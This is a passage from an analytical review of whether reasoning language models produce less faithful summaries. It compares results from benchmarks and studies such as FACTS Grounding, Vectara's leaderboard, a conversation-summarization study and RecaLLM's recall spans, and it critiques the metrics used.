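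People who look closely at disputed summaries also tend to be strict. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, reviewers judged the summary hallucinated in 83% of the disputed cases from one dataset and 73% from the other. This only modestly supports strict counting, because the study didn't separate true additions from false ones.

### Reasons not to count them

A summary that mentions an "animated film" is slightly more useful than one that doesn't, and Bao and colleagues concede that users often value this kind of extra context.

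In *HalluciNot*, Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues (2025) argue that true statements of common knowledge "should not be penalized as hallucinations". They work at AIMon Labs, which develops hallucination detectors for businesses, and worry that employees who see too many false alarms will start to ignore them. Their detector first looks for statements that the supplied text doesn't support, then uses knowledge stored in a language model to check whether those statements are false.

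This would handle "animated" well, since many models will have learned that fact. It wouldn't help much with "cannabis", because what was growing in one warehouse near Ashbourne isn't common knowledge. The second stage also relies on different models having learned similar facts. If the detector and the summarizer have learned the same mistake, it will pass.

A stronger objection to strict counting is that a single rate doesn't show how serious the errors are. On FaithBench's difficult passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-7B both have a hallucination rate of 83.6% when every kind of hallucination counts. When only unwanted hallucinations count, Claude's rate is 49.2% and Qwen's is 70.5%.

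Ding and colleagues had people label 2,044 sentences from summaries of FaithBench passages. About 6% of the sentences by GPT-5, a recent reasoning model, were unfaithful, and another 16% were out-dependent or, much more rarely, ambiguous. GPT-5's error rate is therefore about 6% or 22%, depending on whether the second group counts as errors. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3, which doesn't write a reasoning trace, also had 16% in that group. So additions that rest on outside knowledge aren't unique to reasoning models, though the study didn't include summaries by R1.

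Like Vectara, AIMon Labs favors a definition that suits its product, a detector built to tell true additions from false ones. That doesn't make either definition wrong.

### Strict for some uses, lenient for others

The disagreement is partly about how bad a false addition is compared with how useful a true one is. Do Rosario and colleagues use a scoring rule for answers that also works for additions. Suppose a true addition is worth one point to the reader and a false one costs $k$ points. If the model is right with probability $p$, the addition is worth making only when

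$$p - k\,(1-p) \ge 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge \frac{k}{k+1}$$

If a false detail is four times as bad as a true one is useful ($k$ = 4), the model should add a detail only when it is at least 80% sure. That may be about right for a film guide, and the model can be well over 80% sure of "animated". In a report about a man under arrest, a false detail could be a hundred times as bad as a true one is useful, so the model would have to be about 99% sure of "cannabis". A reader who gets no benefit from additions, such as a lawyer checking what a document says, would want none, however sure the model is.

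No single hallucination rate can suit all of these readers. True additions should count as departures from the source, because the instruction excludes them and a model that makes them can make false ones on other documents. But a leaderboard should report them separately from harmful errors, so that readers could weight each kind for their own use. Vectara's review separated the two for 50 pairs of summaries. Doing so for a random sample of all 1,006 articles, including those on which HHEM treated R1 and V3 alike, would show whether R1 also makes more harmful errors than V3.

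## Summarization experiments beyond Vectara's

Most of the gap between R1 and V3 in Vectara's results depends on one detector, HHEM, and on short news passages. Other researchers have used different detectors on chats, meetings, instructions, scientific papers and medical consultations. If reasoning makes summaries less faithful in general, the effect should appear in their results too.

These experiments differ in how much they change besides the reasoning. R1 and V3 also differ in their training. Prompting an ordinary model to reason keeps its training the same but changes its instructions. The cleanest comparison runs the same model with thinking on and off, but only a few models have been tested this way.

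### Dialogue summaries by related models

*Reasoning or Not?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared o1 with GPT-4o, R1 with V3, and the finished QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The models summarized English messenger chats, everyday English dialogues, Chinese customer-service conversations and long meeting transcripts. The non-reasoning models beat their reasoning counterparts on almost every metric. On the messenger chats, for example, V3 scored 47.2 and R1 scored 43.9 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person.

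Most of the other metrics also compare the summary with a reference, which makes them poor tests of faithfulness. In one chat, Oli reports a car accident on Circle Drive and adds, "I tried to get to the Circle Mall". The reference summary places the accident "near Circle Mall", although nobody in the chat says how far away the mall is. R1's summary uses the same phrase, and V3's doesn't mention the mall. The match raises R1's ROUGE score, but a strict test of faithfulness would count the phrase as an unsupported addition.

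The phrase appeared in R1's trace before it appeared in the summary, as the drift explanation predicts. But R1's prompt also contained ten examples from the same dataset, and their reference summaries may have led it to make such inferences. Jin and colleagues also blame the trace, but the possible hallucination they highlight, Oli's remark about trying to get to the mall, is in the chat.

The study's closest approach to a measure of faithfulness is the version of BARTScore that compares a summary with the dialogue itself. It uses BART, an older language model, to estimate how probable the summary's $m$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are, given the source $x$:

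$$\text{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

The scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. The Chinese scores come from a different BART model, so they aren't comparable with the English ones.

| Model | Messenger chats | Everyday dialogues | Chinese customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | −2.40 | −2.40 | −4.18 |
| V3 | −2.03 | −1.92 | −4.08 |
| QwQ-32B | −2.31 | −2.51 | −4.17 |
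| Qwen2.5-32B | −2.17 | −2.17 | −4.12 |
| o1 | −2.17 | −2.05 | −4.12 |
| GPT-4o | −2.08 | −2.06 | −4.11 |

R1 scores 0.37 lower than V3 on the chats, which means BART gave the tokens in R1's summaries a typical probability about 31% lower than it gave those in V3's. The gap for QwQ-32B is smaller on the chats but still clear on the everyday dialogues, and o1 is nearly level with GPT-4o. Vectara found much the same pattern with HHEM, with large gaps for the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs and almost none for OpenAI's.

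However, BARTScore also falls when a summary accurately rephrases its source, because BART assigns higher probability to the source's own words. On the chats, 70% of the words in R1's summaries did not occur in the dialogue, compared with 66% for V3, so some of R1's deficit could be due to freer wording. Length matters less here, since R1's summaries averaged 30 words and V3's 28.

The prompts may also have favored the non-reasoning models. For each dataset, Jin and colleagues chose the number of examples that worked best for GPT-4o and used that number for every model. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek advises against including examples in the prompt because they make R1 perform worse.

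In a further test, the three non-reasoning models in the comparison (V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B) ranked all six models' summaries of 100 chats. For consistency with the dialogue, they placed V3 above R1 and Qwen2.5-32B above QwQ-32B, with o1 and GPT-4o about level. The test adds little independent evidence because the judges were ranking their own summaries and were told to compare each summary with the reference.

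LLM judges scored R1's traces for the same 100 chats from 1 to 5, and most received a 4 or 5 for staying grounded in the dialogue. Most of the correlations between trace scores and summary quality were weak and not statistically significant. They would probably be stronger if errors in the traces were the main reason for R1's weaker summaries. But most of the grounding scores were so high that they left little variation to correlate with summary quality.

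### Longer answers from longer documents

The largest gap between a reasoning model and a plausible relative comes from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, two early OpenAI reasoning models came last of the nine models tested (scores in percent):

| Non-reasoning model | Score | Reasoning model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.8 | o1-preview | 61.7 |
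| GPT-4o mini | 71.0 | o1-mini | 62.0 |

Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so chance can't explain the gaps. Unhelpful answers can't explain them either, because the check for responses that don't address the request lowered o1-preview's score by just 0.4 points.

Vectara used the same three judges and found that o1 was slightly more faithful than GPT-4o, so the judges alone can't explain why o1-preview did so badly. o1-preview was an earlier release than o1, and the tasks in FACTS Grounding were also harder. The documents average 2,500 tokens, and the requests call for long answers, where one unsupported sentence can make the whole response fail.

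Longer responses could explain the gap only if they were much longer. Before the check for unhelpful answers, 79.8% of GPT-4o's responses passed and 62.1% of o1-preview's. If both models made independent errors at the same rate per claim, o1-preview would have needed about

$$\frac{\ln 0.621}{\ln 0.798} \approx 2.1$$

times as many claims per response. That is possible, but Google didn't publish the lengths of the responses.

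The second version of the benchmark, in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, shows how much reasoning models differ from one another. Its judges are different, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones:

| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 61.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (non-reasoning) | 45.6 |
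| o3 | 36.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 |

OpenAI released o3 and GPT-4.1 in the same month, and o3 scored 9 points lower. GPT-5, a reasoning model OpenAI released four months later, scored 24 points higher than GPT-4.1, so not all of the company's reasoning models share o3's weakness. Vectara's older leaderboard, which used different documents and a different detector, also had o3 behind GPT-4.1.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also the two judges and may have scored their own answers slightly too high, but the bias Google measured in the first version was far too small to explain a 24-point lead. The 20-point drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret because the published table doesn't give either model's reasoning effort.

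FACTS Grounding includes medical and legal documents, but these scores combine all fields. They also don't compare the same model at different levels of thinking, so they can't show whether GPT-5, say, would summarize a legal document more faithfully with less thinking.

### Prompted reasoning and GPT-5

In one part of their study, Yuan and Zhang used the same model, GPT-4.1, to summarize documents with a plain prompt and with eight strategies that made it reason explicitly, including the planning, source-linking and revising procedures described earlier. They also ran o1, o3 and GPT-5 with the plain prompt. They used 100 documents from each of eight datasets, which included news, chats, how-to guides, scientific papers and tables.

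GPT-5 had the best average scores on both faithfulness metrics, AlignScore and SummaC. All eight prompting strategies lowered GPT-4.1's averages. These are some of the results for prompts without examples, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| System | AlignScore | SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 72.2 | 34.1 |
| o3 | 69.6 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1, summarizing the document in chunks | 67.3 | 30.7 |
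| o1 | 65.7 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4.1, linking sentences to sources | 62.2 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4.1, drafting and revising | 60.1 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4.1, choosing the best of several drafts | 60.0 | 31.0 |

Yuan and Zhang conclude that reasoning models are generally more faithful and that prompted reasoning is often less so. But GPT-5 was the only reasoning model to score above GPT-4.1 with its plain prompt, and by less than a point, while o1 and o3 both scored below it.

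GPT-5's good result is consistent with the poor results for prompted reasoning. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 are different models, so GPT-5's lead could come from better training in any area, while the prompting strategies change how a single model works. Several of these strategies also make the model use intermediate texts to write its summary, whereas GPT-5 can reason about the whole document without following a fixed procedure.

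An example from the paper shows how such a procedure can cause an error. A guide to cutting vegetables into thin sticks recommends lengths of two to three inches for cooking and says pieces for eating raw can be a little longer. GPT-5 and plain GPT-4.1 both kept this distinction. When GPT-4.1 summarized the guide in chunks and then combined the results, the summary gave two to three inches as the length for all the sticks. It also added that an even size would "ensure even cooking and presentation", a reason that isn't in the guide.

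GPT-5's faithfulness scores may also have been raised by how closely its summaries kept to the source's wording, since they were the least reworded of all twelve systems' by the paper's measure. Both faithfulness metrics give higher scores to copied wording, so GPT-5 could score higher even if its paraphrases were no more accurate than GPT-4.1's.

### Problems with the AlignScore results

Some of the published AlignScores are hard to believe. On news articles, plain GPT-4.1 scored 83.5, but choosing the best of several drafts lowered its score to 6.4. Each draft came from essentially the plain prompt, so the chosen summaries should have resembled the plain ones. Three other strategies scored between 8 and 12 on the same articles.

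Without the news articles, the picture changes:

| System | Average AlignScore, all eight datasets | Without news articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 72.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5 | 72.9 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4.1, linking sentences to sources | 62.2 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4.1, drafting and revising | 60.1 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4.1, summarizing in chunks | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1, choosing the best draft | 60.0 | 67.7 |

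GPT-5's small lead disappears. Prompted reasoning still does slightly worse, but its largest losses shrink from about 12 points to about 3.

The results for three other strategies and for o1 seem to come from a different scoring setup. These four systems scored 77 to 94 on the how-to guides, while everything else scored 38 to 47. On collections of related news stories, the same four scored 34 to 52 and everything else scored 87 to 90. It's unlikely that o1 was twice as faithful as GPT-5 on how-to guides but little more than half as faithful on news. For one of the three strategies, ordinary step-by-step prompting, the published scores with and without examples in the prompt are also identical to two decimal places on every dataset, so one set must be a copying error.

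GPT-5 had a much bigger lead when the prompt included two examples, with an AlignScore of 70.0 against 57.6 for plain GPT-4.1. More than half of that lead came from scientific papers, where GPT-5 scored 85.6 and GPT-4.1 scored 26.1. Without examples, GPT-4.1 scored 56.3 on the same papers. The examples may have made its summaries less faithful, but they may also have changed its style in a way that lowers its AlignScore.

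### What human raters thought

Two doctoral students rated summaries from five of the systems on a scale of 1 to 5. Their average ratings for faithfulness were:

| System | Scientific papers | Tables | How-to guides | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.50 | 4.30 | 4.45 | 4.42 |
| GPT-4.1, choosing the best draft | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.50 | 4.27 |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 4.15 | 3.90 | 4.60 | 4.22 |
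| GPT-4.1, summarizing in chunks | 4.20 | 4.30 | 4.15 | 4.22 |
| GPT-4.1, extracting sentences first | 3.70 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 3.98 |

GPT-5 again did best overall, although plain GPT-4.1 did better on the how-to guides. Only one of the three prompted reasoning strategies scored below the plain prompt, so the ratings don't support the claim that prompted reasoning usually lowers faithfulness. Choosing the best draft scored slightly above the plain prompt, even though it had the lowest average AlignScore of any system.

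The sample was probably small. Every rating for an individual dataset is a multiple of 0.05, as it would be if two people each gave whole-number ratings to ten summaries. With about thirty summaries per system, GPT-5's lead of 0.2 over plain GPT-4.1 could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5 also scored much higher for completeness, at 4.48 against 3.82, and much lower for conciseness, at 3.17 against 4.03. The raters therefore judged that it included more of the source without becoming less faithful. An LLM judge gave all five systems almost perfect marks for faithfulness, so its scores didn't help distinguish them.

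### Changing the thinking budget

Two smaller tests in the same paper changed only the amount of thinking, not the model or prompt. Yuan and Zhang ran GPT-5 from minimal to high effort on how-to guides, scientific papers and tables. Its AlignScore and SummaC scores both fell as effort rose, AlignScore more steeply. They show these results in a chart without exact figures and interpret them as "over-thinking".

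This conflicts with Vectara's leaderboard, where GPT-5's hallucination rate fell as effort rose. The documents were different, so more thinking might help with short news passages and hurt with scientific papers. More thinking might also make GPT-5 rephrase more, which could lower AlignScore without adding errors. Mujahid and colleagues found this effect when they paraphrased summaries of court judgments. Human ratings at each effort level could settle whether more thinking adds errors, but the raters saw GPT-5's summaries at only one level.

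The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash does have exact figures, here on a scale of 0 to 1:

| Documents | Metric | No thinking | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | AlignScore | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| News | SummaC | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Scientific papers | AlignScore | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Scientific papers | SummaC | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Tables | AlignScore | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
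| Tables | SummaC | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

On scientific papers, the largest budget produced the worst AlignScore and the best SummaC score. Both metrics are supposed to measure faithfulness, so at least one must be affected by something else.

A rough calculation shows which changes in AlignScore are too large to blame on the choice of documents. When scores lie between 0 and 1 and have a mean of $m$, their variance can't exceed $m(1-m)$. For two independent sets of 100 documents with means $m_1$ and $m_2$, the 95% margin of error on the difference is therefore at most about

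$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{m_1(1-m_1)+m_2(1-m_2)}{100}}$$

For the scientific papers, this gives a margin of at most 0.07 for the rise from 0.88 to 0.98 and at most 0.11 for the difference between 0.88 and 0.75, so both changes exceed their margins. The rise from 0.49 to 0.62 on news doesn't exceed its maximum margin of 0.14. The real margins are probably narrower, because Gemini summarized the same documents at every budget.

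So the changes on scientific papers are probably real changes in AlignScore, but they may not reflect changes in faithfulness. ROUGE also fell on the papers at the largest budget, from 0.23 to 0.20, so the summaries may have differed in length or layout. Yuan and Zhang ran each setting only once, so we don't know how much the scores would vary if Gemini summarized the same papers again with the same budget.

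Even the largest token budget in the Gemini test was modest. Arcuschin and colleagues used 1,024 tokens as their low setting and 64,000 as their high one, so the Gemini test can't show what happens with a budget of 64,000 tokens.

### A large test on conversations

The best evidence on switching thinking on and off comes from a much larger study. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations of 128 to 32,000 tokens, with 300 from each of six settings: daily life, media interviews, screenplays, customer service, healthcare and meetings. The prompt was only "Summarize the above conversation", with no instruction to avoid outside knowledge.

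The study measured faithfulness as the share of a summary's claims that the conversation supports. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 split each summary into claims and judged them against the conversation, and three other models checked that the extracted claims matched the summary. The study also measured completeness, the share of the conversation's key facts that the summary covers, and conciseness, the share of summary sentences that contain a key fact.

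Checked against 2,625 human labels, the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a balanced accuracy of 87%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. That is good for a detector, but mistakes still matter when almost all claims are supported, and the models' faithfulness ranged from 91.0% to 96.4%. If the judge wrongly rejected 3% of supported claims, nearly 3 percentage points of every model's apparent error rate would be false alarms.

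Three models ran both with and without thinking: GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and two small Qwen3 models. The table gives their faithfulness in percent, first with thinking off and then with it on:

| Model | All conversations | Meetings | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 95.5 → 95.5 | 97.8 → 97.3 | 95.6 → 96.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.2 → 93.8 | 96.6 → 95.5 | 95.4 → 95.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.9 → 92.6 | 94.9 → 94.3 | 94.2 → 94.5 |

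Thinking made almost no difference overall, though it may have slightly reduced faithfulness. Across the three models and six settings, faithfulness fell in twelve cases, rose in three and stayed the same in three. With thinking on, all three models did worse on meetings, but two of the three did better on healthcare conversations, which are mostly simulated consultations between doctors and patients. There seems to be no comparable test on legal documents.

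Thinking raised completeness by 4 to 6 points and conciseness by 4 to 5 points in all three models. A reader who wants the main points of a meeting might accept a loss of half a point in faithfulness for these gains, but someone preparing a medical record might not.

Two pairs of separately trained models differed by somewhat more than the average effect of switching thinking on in any of the three models. Qwen3-235B scored 93.9% in its thinking version and 95.3% in its non-thinking version, while R1 scored 95.7% and V3 scored 96.2%. (The table of results gives R1 95.3%, but its scores for the six settings average 95.7%, the figure in the text.) These larger gaps fit the training explanation better than the drift explanation, but two pairs are too few to establish a pattern, and the Qwen pair accounts for most of the difference.

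This study tested the May 2025 update of R1 and the March 2025 update of V3, which scored almost the same on Vectara's old leaderboard. Zhou and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between them, but of only one extra unsupported claim in 200. Neither result is close to the fourfold gap in HHEM's scores for the original R1 and V3.

Training and model size can outweigh the presence of a trace. The study classes open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters as small, along with the lightweight versions of commercial models. Averaging its scores within each group gives:

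| Group | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large reasoning models | 70.6% | 83.5% | 95.3% |
| Large non-reasoning models | 58.8% | 77.3% | 95.5% |
| Small reasoning models | 60.8% | 81.5% | 93.9% |
| Small non-reasoning models | 51.4% | 74.7% | 94.6% |

A small reasoning model typically summarized a conversation more concisely than a large non-reasoning one and covered about as much of it, but included more unsupported claims. Greater faithfulness is the main reason for a company to pay for the larger model.

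Models that wrote longer traces weren't more faithful. GPT-5-nano used the most thinking tokens and had a faithfulness of 93.1%, below GPT-5's 96.4%. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of length, because GPT-5-nano is much smaller than GPT-5. A fairer test would vary one model's thinking budget on these conversations, but the study ran each model at only one thinking setting.

All 28 models' summaries were more faithful than the human-written reference summaries that came with the conversations. The references scored 81.6%, and some come from the same datasets that Jin and colleagues used. Summaries that match such references more closely aren't necessarily more faithful, so most of the metrics on which R1 trailed V3 in the dialogue study are poor measures of unsupported additions.

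### Reading and predicting

Thinking may help with some parts of a summary and hurt others. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 with and without extended thinking on questions about a supplied context. Its "perceptual" questions have clear answers that a model can find by careful reading, and its "causal" questions require working out what would happen next. The table gives the hallucination rates:

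| Model | Perceptual, thinking off | Perceptual, thinking on | Causal, thinking off | Causal, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 1.1% | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% | 1.7% | 20.1% | 25.2% |

Thinking cut perceptual errors by more than half but raised causal errors by about a quarter. *HalluWorld* suggests that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps when the answer isn't directly in the text.

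These tests used questions, but summarizing requires both skills too. Copying the date of a meeting correctly takes careful reading, while explaining why a proposal failed may require inferring something the transcript leaves unclear. If the same pattern holds for summaries, thinking would help most when a model sticks to stated facts and do the most harm when it tries to explain or connect them. A single faithfulness score could then stay almost unchanged, as GLM-4.6's did, even if the model made different kinds of errors.

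### The results together

The table lists comparisons roughly from least to most controlled. A minus sign means the reasoning model or setting was less faithful. Units differ between measures, so the sizes of the differences can be compared only within a measure.

| Study | What changed | Measure | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* | GPT-4o to o1-preview | Share of responses passed | −17.1 points |
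| *The FACTS Leaderboard* | GPT-4.1 to o3 | Share of responses passed | −9.4 points |
| *The FACTS Leaderboard* | GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | Share of responses passed | +24.0 points |
| Yuan and Zhang | GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | AlignScore, no examples | +0.7 points |
| Yuan and Zhang | GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | Human rating out of 5 | +0.20 |
| Jin and colleagues | V3 to R1 | BARTScore on chats | −0.37 |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B to QwQ-32B | BARTScore on chats | −0.14 |
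| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o to o1 | BARTScore on chats | −0.09 |
| Zhou and colleagues | V3 to R1, updated versions | Share of claims supported | −0.5 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, non-thinking to thinking version | Share of claims supported | −1.4 points |
| Yuan and Zhang | Eight reasoning prompts for GPT-4.1 | AlignScore, no examples | −4.9 to −12.2 points, with doubtful scores |
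| Yuan and Zhang | GPT-5's effort, minimal to high | AlignScore | Negative, no exact figures |
| Yuan and Zhang | Gemini 2.5 Flash's budget, 0 to 1,024 tokens | AlignScore from 0 to 1 | News +0.04, papers −0.13, tables 0.00 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Thinking off to on in three models | Share of claims supported | 0.0, −0.3 and −0.4 points |
| *HalluWorld* | Thinking off to on in two Claude models | Perceptual questions without hallucination | +1.7 and +2.0 points |
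| *HalluWorld* | Thinking off to on in two Claude models | Causal questions without hallucination | −4.3 and −5.1 points |

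## How reasoning affects copying from the text and reliance on memory

Turning on thinking barely changed the faithfulness of conversation summaries. It could still have made models copy details less accurately or add knowledge from memory, if other improvements offset the harm. Most experiments on these effects use artificial tasks, which, unlike news summaries, can show whether a model copied a detail from the text or remembered it.

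### Copying after a math problem

Whitecross and Rahimi tested copying with a long list of numbered keys, each paired with a string of random characters that no model could guess or have learned in training. In the direct version of the task, the prompt names a key and the model has to give its string. In the other version, the prompt contains a math problem whose solution is the key, so the model has to reason before it can look up the string.

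A model might fail after the math problem because it has lost track of the key rather than because it copies badly. To check this, Whitecross and Rahimi took cases in which the model had solved the problem and cut off its response where the lookup began. They then inserted the correct key and the exact characters that precede the value in the list, so the model only had to copy the value.

The table gives accuracy in percent, first for prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and then for prompts of 64,000 to 128,000. All the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

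| Model | Direct lookup | Lookup after math | After math, key inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.6 / 25.5 | 27.1 / 2.2 | 40.7 / 7.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1 / 15.8 | 32.0 / 2.0 | 32.8 / 5.7 |
| ProLong-8B-512K | 79.5 / 30.3 | 7.7 / 0.0 | 22.2 / 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.1 / 33.8 | 33.0 / 11.9 | 37.7 / 16.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2 / 43.2 | 47.6 / 8.8 | 53.2 / 16.2 |
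| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9 / 37.0 | 53.4 / 14.9 | 52.5 / 17.9 |

Every model did much worse after the math problem, and on the shorter prompts inserting the key closed no more than about a quarter of the gap. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, inserting the key closed none of the gap. In one example, this model correctly worked out that the key was 2880, listed more than 250 keys in its trace and then gave the wrong value. When Whitecross and Rahimi inserted the key and the comma after it, the model wrote the same wrong value.

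Whitecross and Rahimi didn't directly test their idea that the words in a trace interfere with copying. Part of the gap may have a simpler cause, which is when the model gets the key. In some of the direct prompts, the key comes before the list, so the model can match it to its entry while processing the list. When the key is the solution to a math problem, the model has it only after processing every entry.

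The table also compares reasoning models with ordinary counterparts. On direct lookup, which needs no reasoning, Qwen3-8B was 9 points less accurate on the shorter prompts with thinking on than with it off. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's outputs, was 20 points less accurate than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The drift explanation predicts both results. After a math problem, however, the reasoning versions were 5 to 6 points more accurate than their counterparts. The prompt asked every model to work through the problem step by step, so in this case the ordinary models also had to copy after reasoning.

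Copying errors also explain little of R1-Distill's low score after math, since most of its failures were lookups it never tried. On the shorter prompts, it attempted the lookup in only 41% of the cases where it had solved the problem. It gave the right value in 32% of all cases, so copying errors can account for at most about 9% of its responses.

The full-sized R1 seems less fragile. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's traces, asked it to state a historical fact, solve ten competition math problems and then repeat the fact. R1 skipped the opening fact in 30% of the 50 trials, but in the rest it repeated the fact correctly nearly 85% of the time. A single fact is easier to find than one random string among hundreds, but the trace was much longer. In the same study, R1 correctly answered 45.2% of 671 questions about sets of documents averaging 6,000 tokens, while V3 answered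 33.8%, so any loss in copying was smaller than what R1 gained from its training and reasoning.

A long reasoning trace should affect ordinary summaries less than these lookups, because most words in an article are predictable from context and so are easier to reproduce than random characters. It is most likely to cause errors in dosages, invoice numbers and unfamiliar names, which are closer to random strings.

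Bad copying also doesn't explain most of the gap between R1 and V3. It would replace a date or a name with a different one, which contradicts the source. But in Vectara's review, nearly all of R1's extra errors were harmless additions, such as adding "animated" to "2011 film".

### Recall spans

Whitecross and Rahimi's remedy, RecaLLM, lets the model switch into a copying mode while it reasons. The model opens a "recall span" with a special marker and closes it with another. Outside the span it writes freely. Inside, it may only continue an exact passage of its context. If $c$ is the context and $r_{1:k}$ are the $k$ tokens copied so far, the next token must come from the set

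$$\mathcal{A}(c, r_{1:k}) = \{v : c_{i:i+k-1} = r_{1:k} \text{ and } c_{i+k} = v \text{ for some } i\}$$

or be the closing marker. The software gives every other token a probability of zero.

Take the source text about the Øresund Bridge, and treat each word as one token. It says that the bridge "carries a motorway and a railway between Copenhagen and Malmö" and that drivers "pay a toll". Suppose the model opens a span and starts with "a":

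| Copied so far | Possible next words |
|---|---|
| a | motorway, railway, toll |
| a railway | between |
| a railway between | Copenhagen |
| a railway between Copenhagen and | Malmö |

The model chooses "railway" itself, but after that it can only follow the source or stop. It can't add "Sweden", because that word doesn't appear in the source.

However, RecaLLM's restriction guarantees only that the words are an exact copy of something in the context, not that they come from the source text, because the searchable context includes everything the model has already written. If the trace contained "Malmö, Sweden" before the span began, the model could copy "Sweden" from there. For a grounded task, searching only the source would be safer.

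The model also has to learn when to copy and what. Whitecross and Rahimi trained it on 1,600 annotated reasoning traces and then used reinforcement learning on 20,000 tasks. With scores from 0 to 1 for the format $F$, the answer $A$ and the copied evidence $E$, the reward is

$$R = 0.2F + 0.4\cdot\frac{A+E}{2} + 0.4\left(\sqrt{(A+0.01)(E+0.01)} - 0.01\right)$$

A well-formatted response with the right answer earns a reward of 1 if it includes the right evidence and about 0.44 if it includes none of it. An outcome reward would give both the same score.

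After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on lookups after a math problem rose from 23.0% to 97.6% on shorter prompts and from 7.5% to 86.3% on longer ones. Results on two public benchmarks for long prompts, RULER and HELMET, were more mixed:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, average | 81.8 → 92.8 | 80.9 → 87.7 |
| HELMET, average | 37.4 → 53.5 | 35.7 → 53.4 |
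| HELMET, questions about long documents | 33.2 → 35.5 | 36.3 → 34.8 |
| HELMET, summarization | 41.3 → 44.0 | 39.2 → 31.0 |

The large gains were on tasks that require finding and reproducing exact details. Summaries improved slightly with one model and got clearly worse with the other, which may be partly because none of the 20,000 training tasks involved summarization. Whitecross and Rahimi think the remaining difficulty is more in turning the evidence into coherent text than in finding it.

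They also trained a version with the same examples and reward but without the restriction on copying. Averaged over all prompt lengths, it got 72.1% of the lookups after math right, compared with 92.8% for the full system, so most of the improvement came from training. The unrestricted version was better than the full system at answering questions from passages, scoring 69.5 against 63.4 on questions that need one passage and 70.2 against 62.2 on questions that need several. A model can therefore learn to copy well after writing a reasoning trace.

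### How much of a response comes from the text

The most direct evidence that reasoning models draw more on stored knowledge comes from *Lost-in-the-Later*. The study gave six models up to 50 sentences from a Wikipedia article and the prompt "With this information, tell me about [Topic]". Its contextual knowledge score is the usual claim-counting formula written as a percentage, with an entailment model deciding which of a response's $n$ claims $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the context $C$ supports:

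$$\text{CK} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[C \vDash s_i]$$

In a test with 20 sentences of context per topic, GPT-4o scored 72 and the other three non-reasoning models scored between 73 and 76. The reasoning models scored much lower, with o3 at 50 and Qwen3-235B at 55.

The prompt didn't tell the models to use only the supplied sentences, though, so o3 broke no instruction by adding to them. Someone who asks about a topic may well want more information than the 20 sentences contain. The study also didn't compare matched pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models. It included no non-reasoning relative of Qwen3-235B, and any link between o3 and GPT-4o is uncertain.

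The score also doesn't measure how much a model uses its context, although the study's abstract says it does. A response with 15 claims from the context and 5 others scores 75, while one with the same 15 claims and 15 others scores 50, even though both use the context equally. The reasoning models were allowed twice as many tokens as the others, and the study suggests that their longer answers may explain their scores. The result shows that these two models filled more of their answers with outside material when nothing discouraged them, but not that they would do so in a summary.

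The score depended on both the instructions and the task. With 50 sentences of context, Llama 3.2 90B scored 70.5 with the plain prompt and 75.9 when told to use only the provided text. When asked to summarize meetings in five sentences, it scored 83.2, and a stricter prompt raised that to 90.5. The study gives no scores for o3 under the stricter prompts, which would have matched Vectara's test more closely.

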